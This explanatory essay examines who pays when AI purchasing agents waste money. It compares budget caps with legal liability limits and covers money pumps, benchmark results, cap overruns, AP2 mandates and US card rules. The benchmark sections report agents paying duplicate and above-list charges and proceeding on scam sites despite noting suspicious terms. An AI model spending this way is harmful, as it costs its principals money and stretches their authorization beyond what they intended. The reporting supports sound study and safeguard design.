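# Who bears an AI agent's losses: budget caps set by principals compared with legal liability limits

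## Money pumps, market selection and two kinds of cap

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as purchases or trades, for someone else. Its principal, or deployer, is the person or firm that puts it to work and sets its authority. An agent can waste its principal's money or harm a third party, meaning someone who is neither the principal nor a party to a contract about the agent. Two ceilings partly determine who ends up paying. A budget cap is the most the principal allows the agent to spend or lose, and it blocks spending above that amount. A liability limit, which comes from a statute, the corporate form, bankruptcy or a contract, restricts what the responsible party must pay for harm but doesn't prevent harm above that amount.

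On one view, budget caps and liability limits have opposite effects on which agents stay in use. A budget cap leaves the losses with the principal, so a firm that deploys an incoherent agent, one whose choices no single consistent set of preferences and beliefs could produce, grows poorer and the market drives it out. A liability limit shifts part of the loss to outsiders, so the firm can more easily keep running the agent. This view combines the money pump, from decision theory, with the mid-century economic idea that markets select among firms much as nature selects among organisms.

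### A money pump with numbers

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent must hold one of three cloud-storage contracts, A, B or C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap a contract for one it prefers. These preferences are cyclic, so none of the three contracts ranks highest.

The agent starts with contract A. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and one dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The dealer then offers B for C and a dollar, and then A for B and a dollar, and the agent accepts both. It now holds the contract it began with and is three dollars poorer. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. The agent's preferences allow the cycle to repeat. With 1,000 dollars to spend, it will make 1,000 swaps and end up with C, the contract it got for one dollar in the first swap.

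Gustafsson (2022) tells the same story in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosopher's defence of this style of reasoning. In his version, a professor pays a dean 20 dollars three times and ends up with the job offer he started with and 60 dollars less. But Gustafsson does not find the simple version of the argument very convincing, because an agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid the pump by reasoning backwards from the last one. If it held B, it would certainly pay to get A, so accepting B at the second step means finishing with A and three dollars less. The agent likes C better than that. It therefore buys C at the first step and refuses the next offer, having spent one dollar on a contract it prefers to the one it started with.

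Gustafsson responds by changing the order of the offers. The dealer first asks for a dollar to go away and leave the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the dealer offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. At the last offer the agent would take C. So at the second offer its real choice is between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer, its choice is therefore between A less a dollar and B, and it prefers A by enough to pay the dollar. It has paid for something it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the set-up until the agent pays more than a million dollars, provided that small sweeteners, such as a penny, don't change its preferences. Foresight alone therefore doesn't prevent the money pump, though a budget cap would limit the agent's losses.

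He also requires that the dealer know nothing the agent doesn't, which matters once real money is involved. Losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. If a swindler sells the purchasing agent a worthless contract, the sale shows only that the agent lacked a fact. But a principal who reads the account afterwards sees missing money whether the agent was irrational or uninformed, and either loss has the same effect in the market.

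### The coherence argument as a claim about selection

The coherence argument uses money pumps to make predictions about AI. Omohundro (2009) gives an early version in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture to AI researchers. Omohundro argues that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, which means choosing the option whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Otherwise others can exploit it, and it will lose resources and get nothing in return by its own standards. Adversaries have a reason to look for such weaknesses and take the money, so other agents in an economy push each one towards rational behaviour, as competing species do in evolution.

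On this reading, the argument is about selection. Exploitable agents lose resources, and less exploitable ones replace them. Omohundro notes that economic and evolutionary pressures can act only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. He also expects self-improving systems to repair weaknesses that nobody has yet found, but that forecast is about how such systems will modify themselves and doesn't depend on market selection.

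Company boards suggest that a good deal of incoherence can survive when nobody exploits it. Three directors who vote by majority can easily prefer plan X to plan Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each director's own ranking is consistent. This happens if the first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Firms have continued to decide by majority vote under stiff competition, presumably because rivals can't offer the board trades that exploit the cycle.

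John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, an essay on what kinds of agent a selective environment tends to produce, points out that coherence theorems do not directly concern selection. They show that some other strategy beats the incoherent one, and one then expects selection to favour that other strategy, all else equal. That qualification matters because selection can act only if the loss falls on someone whose business the market can shrink, or on someone who can replace the agent.

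Omohundro gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ever improving his position. No dealer profits from this, and the driving is pure waste. Suppose we add that the car burns fuel, which he pays for, and puts out exhaust, which people along the road breathe. The fuel bill will sooner or later ruin him or make him notice that he is going in circles. The exhaust will do neither, however much of it there is, unless somebody can bill him for it. The same incoherent preferences produce both kinds of waste, but only the fuel bill exposes those preferences to selection.

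The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people cite do not show that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility is exploitable. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences over gambles obey four axioms, and it contains nothing about losing money. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley argues that an agent can violate this axiom without becoming exploitable. Suppose the purchasing agent has no preference between a faster contract and a more secure one, and would still have none if either were a dollar cheaper. A dealer might hope to move it from the fast contract to the secure one, and then back to the fast one at a dollar more. But the agent can follow a rule of never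 taking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards, and has no cycles or similar faults in its strict preferences, the rule never makes it act against its preferences, and no pump of this kind works on it.

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that the conclusion still holds for agents with complete preferences, and that the missing assumption was already known. Even if they are right, the objection narrows what a market could be selecting against. Both sides accept that cyclic preferences remain exploitable. But even Gustafsson, who sets out to defend all the axioms, reports that he can find only something close to a money pump for one of them, continuity. So the case for market discipline should rest on cycles and similar faults, which cost money, and not on every departure from expected utility.

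### Exit and replacement

The economic half of the argument is older than AI agents. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked how economists could predict what firms do if firms can't foresee the results of their choices. He answered that predictions can rest on market selection. Firms that realize positive profits survive and "those who suffer losses disappear", whatever their motives or methods of reasoning. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be.

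Milton Friedman used the same idea in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize their returns. He argued that even if habit or pure chance determines what a business does, the business prospers and gains resources to expand when its behavior happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would have done. Otherwise it tends to lose resources, and only resources from outside can keep it going. This exception for outside resources gets little attention, but liability limits make it important.

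Alchian's account gives two reasons to doubt that markets will eliminate incoherent agents in particular. First, a firm needs only to be profitable relative to its actual competitors, which it can be despite many faults. A purchasing agent that loses three dollars a day to a money pump but saves 500 dollars a day in clerical wages is a good investment, at least until a rival has one that saves as much without the loss. Second, luck matters a lot. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss is back level with the other player. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If enough firms deploy agents, some careless firms will last a long time by luck, and their survival will not show that they manage their agents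 well.

Selection can act on agents in two ways. In selection by exit, deployers that lose money shrink or fail, and others take their market share. When a deployer fails, its agent goes with it. In selection by replacement, a principal sees an agent's losses and swaps, retrains or restricts the agent, while the firm carries on. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's ideas, gives an example of each. Market traders thrive or go bankrupt depending on their results, and an AI researcher scraps some agent designs and keeps others.

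Alchian drew a similar distinction between an environment that "adopts" suitable firms and firms that adapt themselves, by copying visible successes or by trial and error. He was doubtful about trial and error, which leads to the best action only if each trial can be classed as a success or a failure and results improve steadily on the way to the best one. When conditions keep changing, nobody can compare one trial with the next, and the only remaining test is whether the firm survives or exits. A principal with two agents is often better placed than Alchian's firms, because it can give both the same list of purchases and compare the bills. But it must still be able to see the loss and trace it to the agent.

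A firm exits the market only when its losses are large relative to its capital. An agent can be replaced over a three-dollar discrepancy, if somebody reads the account and cares. The agent doesn't have to recognize its own mistake. One with cyclic preferences wouldn't, because it regards every swap as an improvement, but the principal, who wanted storage at a low price, disagrees. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys, for economists, the formal results on how strong and how fast each process is.

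A third party who suffers the loss is in a much weaker position than the principal. She can't replace or retrain an agent that belongs to someone else, and her loss doesn't reduce the deployer's capital unless she can make the deployer pay.

### The two caps as formulas

Let X be the loss that an agent would run up by spending if nothing stopped it, and let B be the budget cap. Then

principal's loss = min(X, B)

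where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. All of this falls on the principal, at least initially, since a refund or an insurance policy may move some of it later. The remainder, X − B where X is larger, never occurs. Take an agent that would lose 5,000 dollars and give it a budget of 1,000. It loses 1,000 and outsiders lose nothing. The other 4,000 dollars stay in the principal's account. In a money pump one outsider does rather well, because the 1,000 dollars have gone to the dealer, and this is what gives dealers a reason to look for such agents.

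Now let H be harm that an agent does to others, and let C be the liability limit. The harm occurs in full, and the formulas only divide it:

responsible party pays = min(H, C)

others bear = max(H − C, 0)

where "max" means the larger, so that others bear nothing as long as the harm stays below the limit. The two lines always add up to H. If an agent does 10 million dollars of harm and the limit is 1 million, the responsible party pays 1 million and 9 million stays with others. A loss that falls on the principal whose agent caused it is an internalized loss, and a loss that falls on anyone else is an externalized one. When the principal is the responsible party, as it often but not always is, the limit in this example internalizes a tenth of the harm and externalizes the rest.

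C can arise without anyone choosing a figure. Company law normally limits shareholders' losses to what they have put in, and a judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe, can in practice lose only what it owns. The limit has no effect until the harm exceeds it. If C is 1 million dollars, the responsible party bears the full cost of a 600,000-dollar harm. Above the limit, someone else bears each further dollar of harm. When a budget cap blocks a further dollar of spending, neither the principal nor anyone else pays it.

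X and H measure different things, and one agent can produce both. Suppose, combining the two examples, that an agent with a 1,000-dollar budget would lose 5,000 dollars without that cap, and that it also does 10 million dollars of harm under a 1-million-dollar liability limit. Its principal, if liable, loses 1,001,000 dollars, and others lose 9 million. Friedman allowed that a loss-making business could continue if it received outside resources. The 9 million dollars that the principal does not pay has much the same effect on its accounts as a 9-million-dollar contribution from people who never agreed to it and have no say over the agent.

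## Agents that buy data on a fixed budget

When an agent buys data from online sellers on a client's fixed budget, only the client bears the loss from a bad purchase. The budget limits how much a dishonest seller can take, and the client has receipts for the purchases. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 AI models in this position.

Each model did 80 payment tasks. In a typical task, the client asked for the combined market value of some companies, set a budget of a few cents, and required an expense report. The agent chose which simulated sellers of share prices and company filings to buy from, and paid them in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the US dollar. The payments were real, although all the sellers shared one wallet. Unlike with many card payments, the buyer can't reverse a stablecoin payment once it settles.

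Some sellers set traps by asking the agent to pay again for data it had already bought, quoting more than their own list price, or delivering the wrong thing. An agent could look up the list price and its past purchases before paying, but the models still paid again in 52 of 108 encounters with a repeat charge (48%) and accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price (17%). Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trap. Three models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors.

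### Keeping to the budget and still losing money

Of the 80 tasks, 27 tested whether the agent could get its data on a tight budget, and 26 put it among dishonest sellers. The rest tested calculation and bookkeeping. Some models did far better on the budget tasks than on the adversarial ones:

| Model | Budget tasks passed | Adversarial tasks passed | Average cost per payment task |
|---|---|---|---|
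| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | $0.263 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 96.2% | $0.764 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 26.9% | $0.436 |
| Beam 1.0 | 85.2% | 61.5% | $0.127 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.1% | 7.7% | $0.069 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only seven of the 26 adversarial ones, so a client who checked only whether it kept to its budget would have found nothing wrong. The adversarial score depends on more than how often an agent falls for traps. Beam 1.0 passed more of the adversarial tasks than Sonnet, yet it fell for 13.2% of the traps it met, compared with 8.0% for Sonnet.

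One task shows that an agent can stay within its cap and still pay a dishonest charge. Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a budget of 2.4 cents and had made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid and finished with 1.1 cents unspent. If it had kept agreeing, the seller could have charged it for the same filing another 11 times before it reached the cap. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for a full cent, and passed the task, though it spent 2.2 cents in total compared with Sonnet's 1.3.

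Chen and colleagues also estimate how much of each model's spending is waste. Out of every $100, Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, at $21.0, and GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, at $70.8. Most of this is not money that sellers took. Half the weight in the estimate goes to a separate set of 76 research questions, where an answer scoring 80 out of 100 counts as 20% waste. A failed payment task counts at its full cost, including the cost of running the model, even if the only error was a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent. Fable's $21 comes entirely from imperfect answers and a failed task, not from payment errors.

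The client's budget limited only what the agent paid for data, not the cost of running the models. In the same cost data, this computation made up between 58.4% and 99.9% of the cost of the research questions. Fable spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data and $2.20 on computation.

These results are tentative, partly because each model did each task only once. Sonnet paid all nine of the repeat charges it met across the 80 tasks, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of paying them could be as low as about 70%. The sums were also tiny, and an agent that doesn't contest a tenth of a cent might contest a thousand dollars. The authors work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that all 12 models ran through, so the company stands to gain if clients trust agents with money.

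### Sure loss and incoherence

If one payment would have been enough, paying twice leaves the client worse off for certain. But this alone doesn't make the agent incoherent in the strict sense, because consistent preferences and beliefs could easily produce the same behaviour. The agent might believe that the first payment had failed, or trust whatever sellers tell it. It might also care about finishing the task and place no value on unspent budget, in which case it should, by its own lights, pay any demand that fits the budget. Sonnet's nine payments out of nine look to me-

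 on only nine trials, admittedly - more like a rule of this kind than like confusion. And in the filing example, if the choice by then was between a tenth of a cent to the old seller and a full cent to a new one, even a client who counts every cent might prefer to pay twice.

Repeat charges come close to meeting Gustafsson's condition that the dealer know nothing the agent doesn't, because the agent can look up its own purchases. It would be better evidence of incoherence if an agent paid again for data even though it had the receipt in view, preferred to save its client's money, and could have the data without paying again.

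In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent six models to them on ordinary errands, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, the agents paid, or handed over the password or other details the site wanted, on 11% to 35% of the sites. When the researchers then asked the same models to look around the same sites and judge whether they were scams, the models recognised 88% to 100% of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell for 35% of the scams while running errands, though it recognised 98% when asked to judge them.

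One explanation is that the model's beliefs depend on how the user phrases the request, which would be a kind of incoherence. Another is that an agent carrying out a task never considers whether the site is genuine. Inattention can't explain every case, because some agents noted suspicious terms and went ahead anyway. They sometimes treated the user's instructions as authority to accept whatever the site added. One agent sent a $150 deposit to a private owner even though, according to the site, the deposit would not count towards the rental. An agent that interprets instructions this broadly may also treat a budget as permission to spend all of it.

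A client who finds a duplicate charge will want to stop it whatever the cause. But neither experiment offered an agent a cycle of trades, so the experiments are better evidence of selection against careless spending than of selection against cyclic preferences.

### How soon a principal would notice

Losses of a tenth of a cent won't drive any deployer out of the market, so market exit will eliminate few of the agents that waste money. Deployers can replace those agents much sooner, because every duplicate payment leaves a record.

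Suppose that an agent pays a repeat charge with probability p each time it meets one, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of at least one duplicate payment in n encounters is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.48, the average over the 12 models, the chance of at least one duplicate payment in five encounters is 1 − 0.52^5, or about 96%. A principal who reads each receipt as it arrives still loses one duplicate payment, because that payment is the first sign of the fault.

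Individual models varied widely around this average, however. Opus refused all nine of its repeat charges, Sonnet paid all nine, and five of the 12 models never paid twice. Someone using Sonnet would probably discover the problem at the first repeat charge, while someone using Opus might never have the problem. An occasional fault takes longer to find. If p is 10%, the chance of seeing the fault within five repeat charges is only 41%, and it takes 29 to reach a 95% chance. Repeat charges are presumably also much rarer among real sellers than in a benchmark built around them, which delays both discovery and losses.

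The calculation also assumes that somebody reads every receipt. If the principal checks one receipt in ten, the 96% falls to about 22%. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, argues in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that security teams rarely watch the bills and finance departments rarely examine how agents work. Forcepoint has an interest in making this argument, but the division of labour she describes is familiar.

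*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes a seller with the right web address, the right payment account and a real service, who charges 30% more than its own list price. The seller passes every identity check, and six of the 20 kinds of fraud in the benchmark have this form. To catch the overcharge, the principal needs the price list as well as the receipt.

The principal must then decide whether the fault is worth fixing. Moving from Sonnet to Opus adds about 33 cents to the average payment task. Sonnet incurred roughly one duplicate charge for every nine tasks, so each duplicate would have to cost nearly three dollars for the switch to pay for itself through avoided duplicates alone. GPT-6.1 Sol is an easier choice because it costs less than Sonnet and avoided every trap. But a principal who compared only costs would pick GPT-6 Luna, which was the cheapest of the 12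 models and passed the fewest adversarial tasks.

Choosing a model by profit can go wrong in a similar way. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year in which about a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided fraud best and finished in the middle on profit. As with Alchian's firms, a model can have an expensive fault and still be the best one available.

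The principal can also keep the model and restrict it. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. Repeat charges and above-list quotes made up 112 of the 141 traps that succeeded, so these two simple checks, run outside the model, could block most of them. This would save the principal money and remove much of the reason to replace the model.

### Caps that leak

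All of this assumes that spending stops at the cap. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents from public bug reports for open-source software used to build agents. In these incidents, which date from 2023 to 2026, agents ran up unexpected bills for the use of AI models. The largest was about 2,150 dollars of unintended spending, reported by one user. Another user spent 235 dollars in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of a loop in how it condensed its history.

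Khan searched for failures, so his catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. He reports finding no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid, but bug reports would rarely include such cases. He also examined a wider set of 110 reports, which adds missing features and requests for them. He attributes 27 of these to retry loops, where an agent keeps repeating a failed step, and 12 to software with no overall spending limit. These counts are rough because a second rater often disagreed about the causes.

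The bills went to the deployers. When a budget cap fails, the principal bears the loss it should have blocked, at least if the principal can pay. The principal therefore has more reason to fix the agent than if the cap had worked. Harm above a liability limit gives the responsible party no such extra reason.

How well a cap limits spending depends on what it counts and when it is checked. Some software limits the number of calls to a model, but that number is a poor guide to the bill when calls differ in price. Khan tested such limits against a target of about half a cent, and spending reached as much as 1,395% of the target. Other software adds up the dollars but checks the total only after each call returns, so the call that exceeds the cap still goes through. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, similarly warns that a check made only after the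 model's replies overshoots while the agent's tools are running.

Agents working in parallel make this worse. If two sub-agents read a parent agent's remaining balance of $10 at the same moment, each may spend $8, for a total of $16. Khan reproduced this race condition 30 times with an ordinary shared counter, and spending exceeded the cap every time. It never did when a lock made the sub-agents take turns.

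More generally, suppose one step can cost at most s and up to k steps can start at once. If the software checks only that spending so far is below the budget B, the principal can lose almost B + ks. An agent with a 1,000-dollar budget that can start ten 200-dollar purchases at once could spend almost 3,000 dollars.

A prepaid balance limits spending only if somebody has to approve the next payment. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set his account to buy another 1,000 dollars of model usage automatically whenever it needed topping up. According to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, he learned from his phone that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him 1,000 dollars.

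A limit can be displayed and recorded without being enforced, and this failure is hard to notice. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report finding it in their own system for running agents, after they had proved theorems about the system's limits. The limit was on running time, but a spending limit could fail in the same way. All 69 of their task definitions declared the limit. The software validated the number, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards, but compared it with the clock only between attempts, so it could not stop an attempt that had already begun. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

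The fault had hidden a second one, which was that most tasks had unworkably short time limits. Of the 69 tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds for a single turn. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a dummy worker that finished in 0.4 seconds.

Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If none would, the limit is only nominal. When they tried this by removing their own repair, a task with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and the test failed, as it should.

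## Card payments and signed mandates: who pays for an agent's bad purchase

Even a budget cap that works perfectly limits only the size of a loss. If an agent with a 1,000-dollar budget wastes 900 dollars on a card purchase, its principal bears the loss first. A refund can then shift that loss to the bank that issued the card, the seller, or the company that makes the agent. Each party can respond to the agent differently, so who ends up paying also affects which agents stay in use.

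Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents still make few consumer card purchases, although assistants such as Meta's Muse have recently started making them. Many of the rules on who pays are therefore still drafts or promises, but the methods customers use to give agents permission to spend are more developed.

### What the customer signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. According to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, its assistant Gemini now uses AP2 to shop, and users can set a hard spending cap.

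AP2 works through mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Suppose a customer wants two tickets to a Saturday concert, will pay up to 1,000 dollars, and won't be available when they go on sale. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent turns her request into two "open" mandates, which list conditions instead of a finished order, and tells her what it understands her to want.
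2. A screen run by ordinary software, not by a language model, shows her the conditions. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that other software can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs it. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for that basket and price.
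4. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the payment against her conditions and issues a token that stands in for the card number.
5. The seller checks the basket against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment.
6. The seller and the processor send back signed receipts.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a customer can set, including a minimum and maximum amount, permitted sellers and cards, payment dates, and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. A total budget applies only to a reusable mandate, so the 1,000 dollars for the tickets would be a maximum amount. With a reusable mandate, whoever checks a payment must add it to what the agent has already spent. If the agent has spent 900 dollars of a 1,000-dollar budget, a payment of 101 dollars fails.

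Such a total is open to the race condition that Khan reproduced, in which two purchases are checked against the same balance. AP2 forbids an agent to present another mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but this relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The units could also cause errors. AP2 defines the maximum amount in whole cents, though one of its examples is 100.50, and it gives no unit for the budget, where the example is 1000.00. If a developer entered a 1,000-dollar budget as 100,000 cents and the software treated the figure as dollars, the agent's budget would be a hundred times too large.

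The seller sees the checkout mandate, which lists the goods. The credential provider, the card network, the payment processor and possibly the issuer see the payment mandate, which lists the amount, the seller and the card. The payment mandate identifies the basket only by a hash, a code computed from the basket's contents. Anyone who has the basket can check it against the code, but nobody can read the basket from the code alone. Hiding the basket protects the customer's privacy, but it also contributes to the problem described in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), where a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

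To settle a dispute, someone has to collect the two mandates and their receipts and check that the codes match. Together, these records are evidence of what the customer approved, what the agent ordered and what the seller accepted. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them, how a bank obtains the seller's half, or who wins the dispute. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the issuer among those who might be accountable, and leaves the payment networks to set liability rules.

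Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that agent protocols in general can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it. They have a stake in this claim because they are proposing their own legal registry to fill the gap, but AP2's documentation supports it.

### Four ways to pay for the wrong tickets

Now suppose the agent buys two tickets for 900 dollars, but for Friday. The mandate named the concert and the maximum price but not the day, and the customer approved it without noticing the omission, so every check passes. She can't go on Friday, and the seller doesn't accept returns.

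When the principal pays, the customer loses 900 dollars and will probably change agents or read the next mandate more carefully. Selection works here mainly through customers replacing their agents. Exit plays little part because a loss on concert tickets doesn't put a household out of business, though losing 900 dollars a week might close a small firm.

A Gemini user could easily end up in this position. Google admits that Gemini still makes mistakes but doesn't promise in its announcement to pay for them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, Google Wallet shows the budget, the permitted shops and the receipts but doesn't handle refunds. Google's *Pay on an app or website* directs customers with a wrong charge to the merchant first and then to their bank.

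If the issuer refunds the customer's 900 dollars, the issuer bears the loss. The customer loses only some time, so she has less reason to switch agents. The issuer can stop accepting purchases by that agent, raise its charges, or try to recover the money from the seller.

**The merchant takes a chargeback.** In a chargeback, the issuer takes the payment back from the merchant through the card network. The merchant can contest this but starts at a disadvantage. Mekkaoui points out in *Chargebacks* that by then the issuer has already treated the payment as fraudulent and refunded the customer, whom it wants to keep happy. If the concert is over, the merchant has lost both the money and the chance to resell the seats, and it may also owe its bank a fee. The customer's cap doesn't limit these extra costs.

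The seller can't retrain the agent, but it can refuse to deal with agents. Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) reports that United Airlines, Delta and Amazon have banned shopping agents from their sites. Whatever their reasons, such a ban excludes careful agents as well as careless ones, and it shrinks the market for agents without improving the agents in it.

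**The agent's vendor compensates the customer.** The company that makes the agent is best placed to fix the fault for every customer at once. If the same misreading costs 1,000 customers 900 dollars each, a vendor that repaid them all would lose 900,000 dollars and have a strong reason to find the cause. However, a liability cap in its terms of service may spare it most of that loss.

A wallet provider could also pay. Link, the digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, takes refund requests for purchases made by agents that customers have connected to it, and refuses requests where it finds fraud or abuse.

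A loss that the vendor pays counts as externalized, but it probably creates more pressure to improve the agent's design than the same loss spread over 1,000 customers.

### When a purchase counts as authorized

US law protects consumers mainly against unauthorized payments. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to the lesser of $50 or the value obtained before the cardholder notifies the issuer. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit.

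If the ticket purchase were unauthorized, the customer would therefore owe at most 50 dollars, and someone else would bear at least 850. This is a liability limit operating inside a budget cap. Writing X for the loss without any cap, B for the budget and C for the legal limit, as before, her share is

principal's loss = min(X, B, C)

when C applies. For a purchase she authorized, C drops out and she owes the full 900.

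The official commentary on Regulation Z makes it hard to call the ticket purchase unauthorized. A cardholder who gives a relative or coworker her card and permission to use it is liable for that person's charges, even those that exceed the permission, until she tells the issuer that the person may no longer use it. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, so an agent isn't one. But the customer would probably have to pay whether a court treated the agent as her tool or its vendor as the person she authorized.

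Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments. A consumer whose card or other "access device" is lost or stolen owes up to 50 dollars if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and up to 500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the statement that shows them, she can be liable without limit for later ones that a report would have prevented.

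These limits don't protect a customer who gave the access device to the person who made the transfer, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A customer who gives an agent her debit-card number has therefore probably lost protection against its mistakes. The answer is less clear for a token under AP2, because Regulation E defines an access device as a means of access that the consumer may use to start transfers, and she can't use a token that works only with the agent's key. A court might or might not accept that distinction.

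The commentaries on both regulations treat a payment as unauthorized when someone obtained the card or access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. It is unsettled whether this covers a payment that a website tricks an authorized agent into making, as the scam sites did in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute even an authorized charge if she didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. That would help if the seller had sent the wrong tickets, but it sent the ones the agent ordered. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* discusses a similar case, in which an agent buys running shoes the customer would never have chosen, and argues that the harder question may be whether anyone can prove what she authorized. A signed mandate can supply that proof, but it may help the bank refuse a refund as easily as it helps the customer get one.

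Firms have less protection than households. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Regulation Z's 50-dollar limit also covers business credit cards, but an organization whose employees have ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. So a company that deploys a purchasing agent is more likely than a household to bear the agent's losses itself, as the simple view of budget caps assumes.

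The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, deals with the contract between buyer and seller. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start or respond to an action without review by an individual. Two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing, so the customer can't cancel the tickets simply because no human saw the order.

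The Act does let an individual undo some errors made when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and have had no benefit from it. This rule would cover a shopper who typed 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page. It fits the concert ticket purchase poorly, because the buyer's own agent made the error and the seller's system did nothing unusual.

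Another of the Act's rules might help the customer if the mandate had said Saturday. When two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting transmission errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. AP2 requires the seller to test the basket against every condition in the checkout mandate. The customer could argue that the seller had skipped this agreed check, but a court might answer that the agent ordered the wrong tickets and transmitted the order correctly. Where neither rule applies, the Act leaves the error to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

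### What card companies promised in 2026

On 14 April, American Express announced protection that goes beyond these rules, covering erroneous purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will offer it "in the future", on US credit cards. The agent must send the company a record of what the customer wanted, which she has authenticated. She must first try to return the purchase where possible. American Express would then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges that the error caused.

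If that record specifies Saturday, the customer has a good claim for her 900 dollars. If it specifies only a concert for less than 1,000 dollars, the Friday tickets match it and she has no good claim. American Express may also reject claims based on subjective wishes, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A customer who asked for really nice seats and got poor ones might have to bear the loss. The company can change the terms or suspend purchases by agents at any time.

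Ant International, the payments company behind the Alipay+ network, has a money-back guarantee that covers merchants against risks specific to agents, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. The guarantee is part of a protocol launched in April 2026 that also gives each agent a trust rating.

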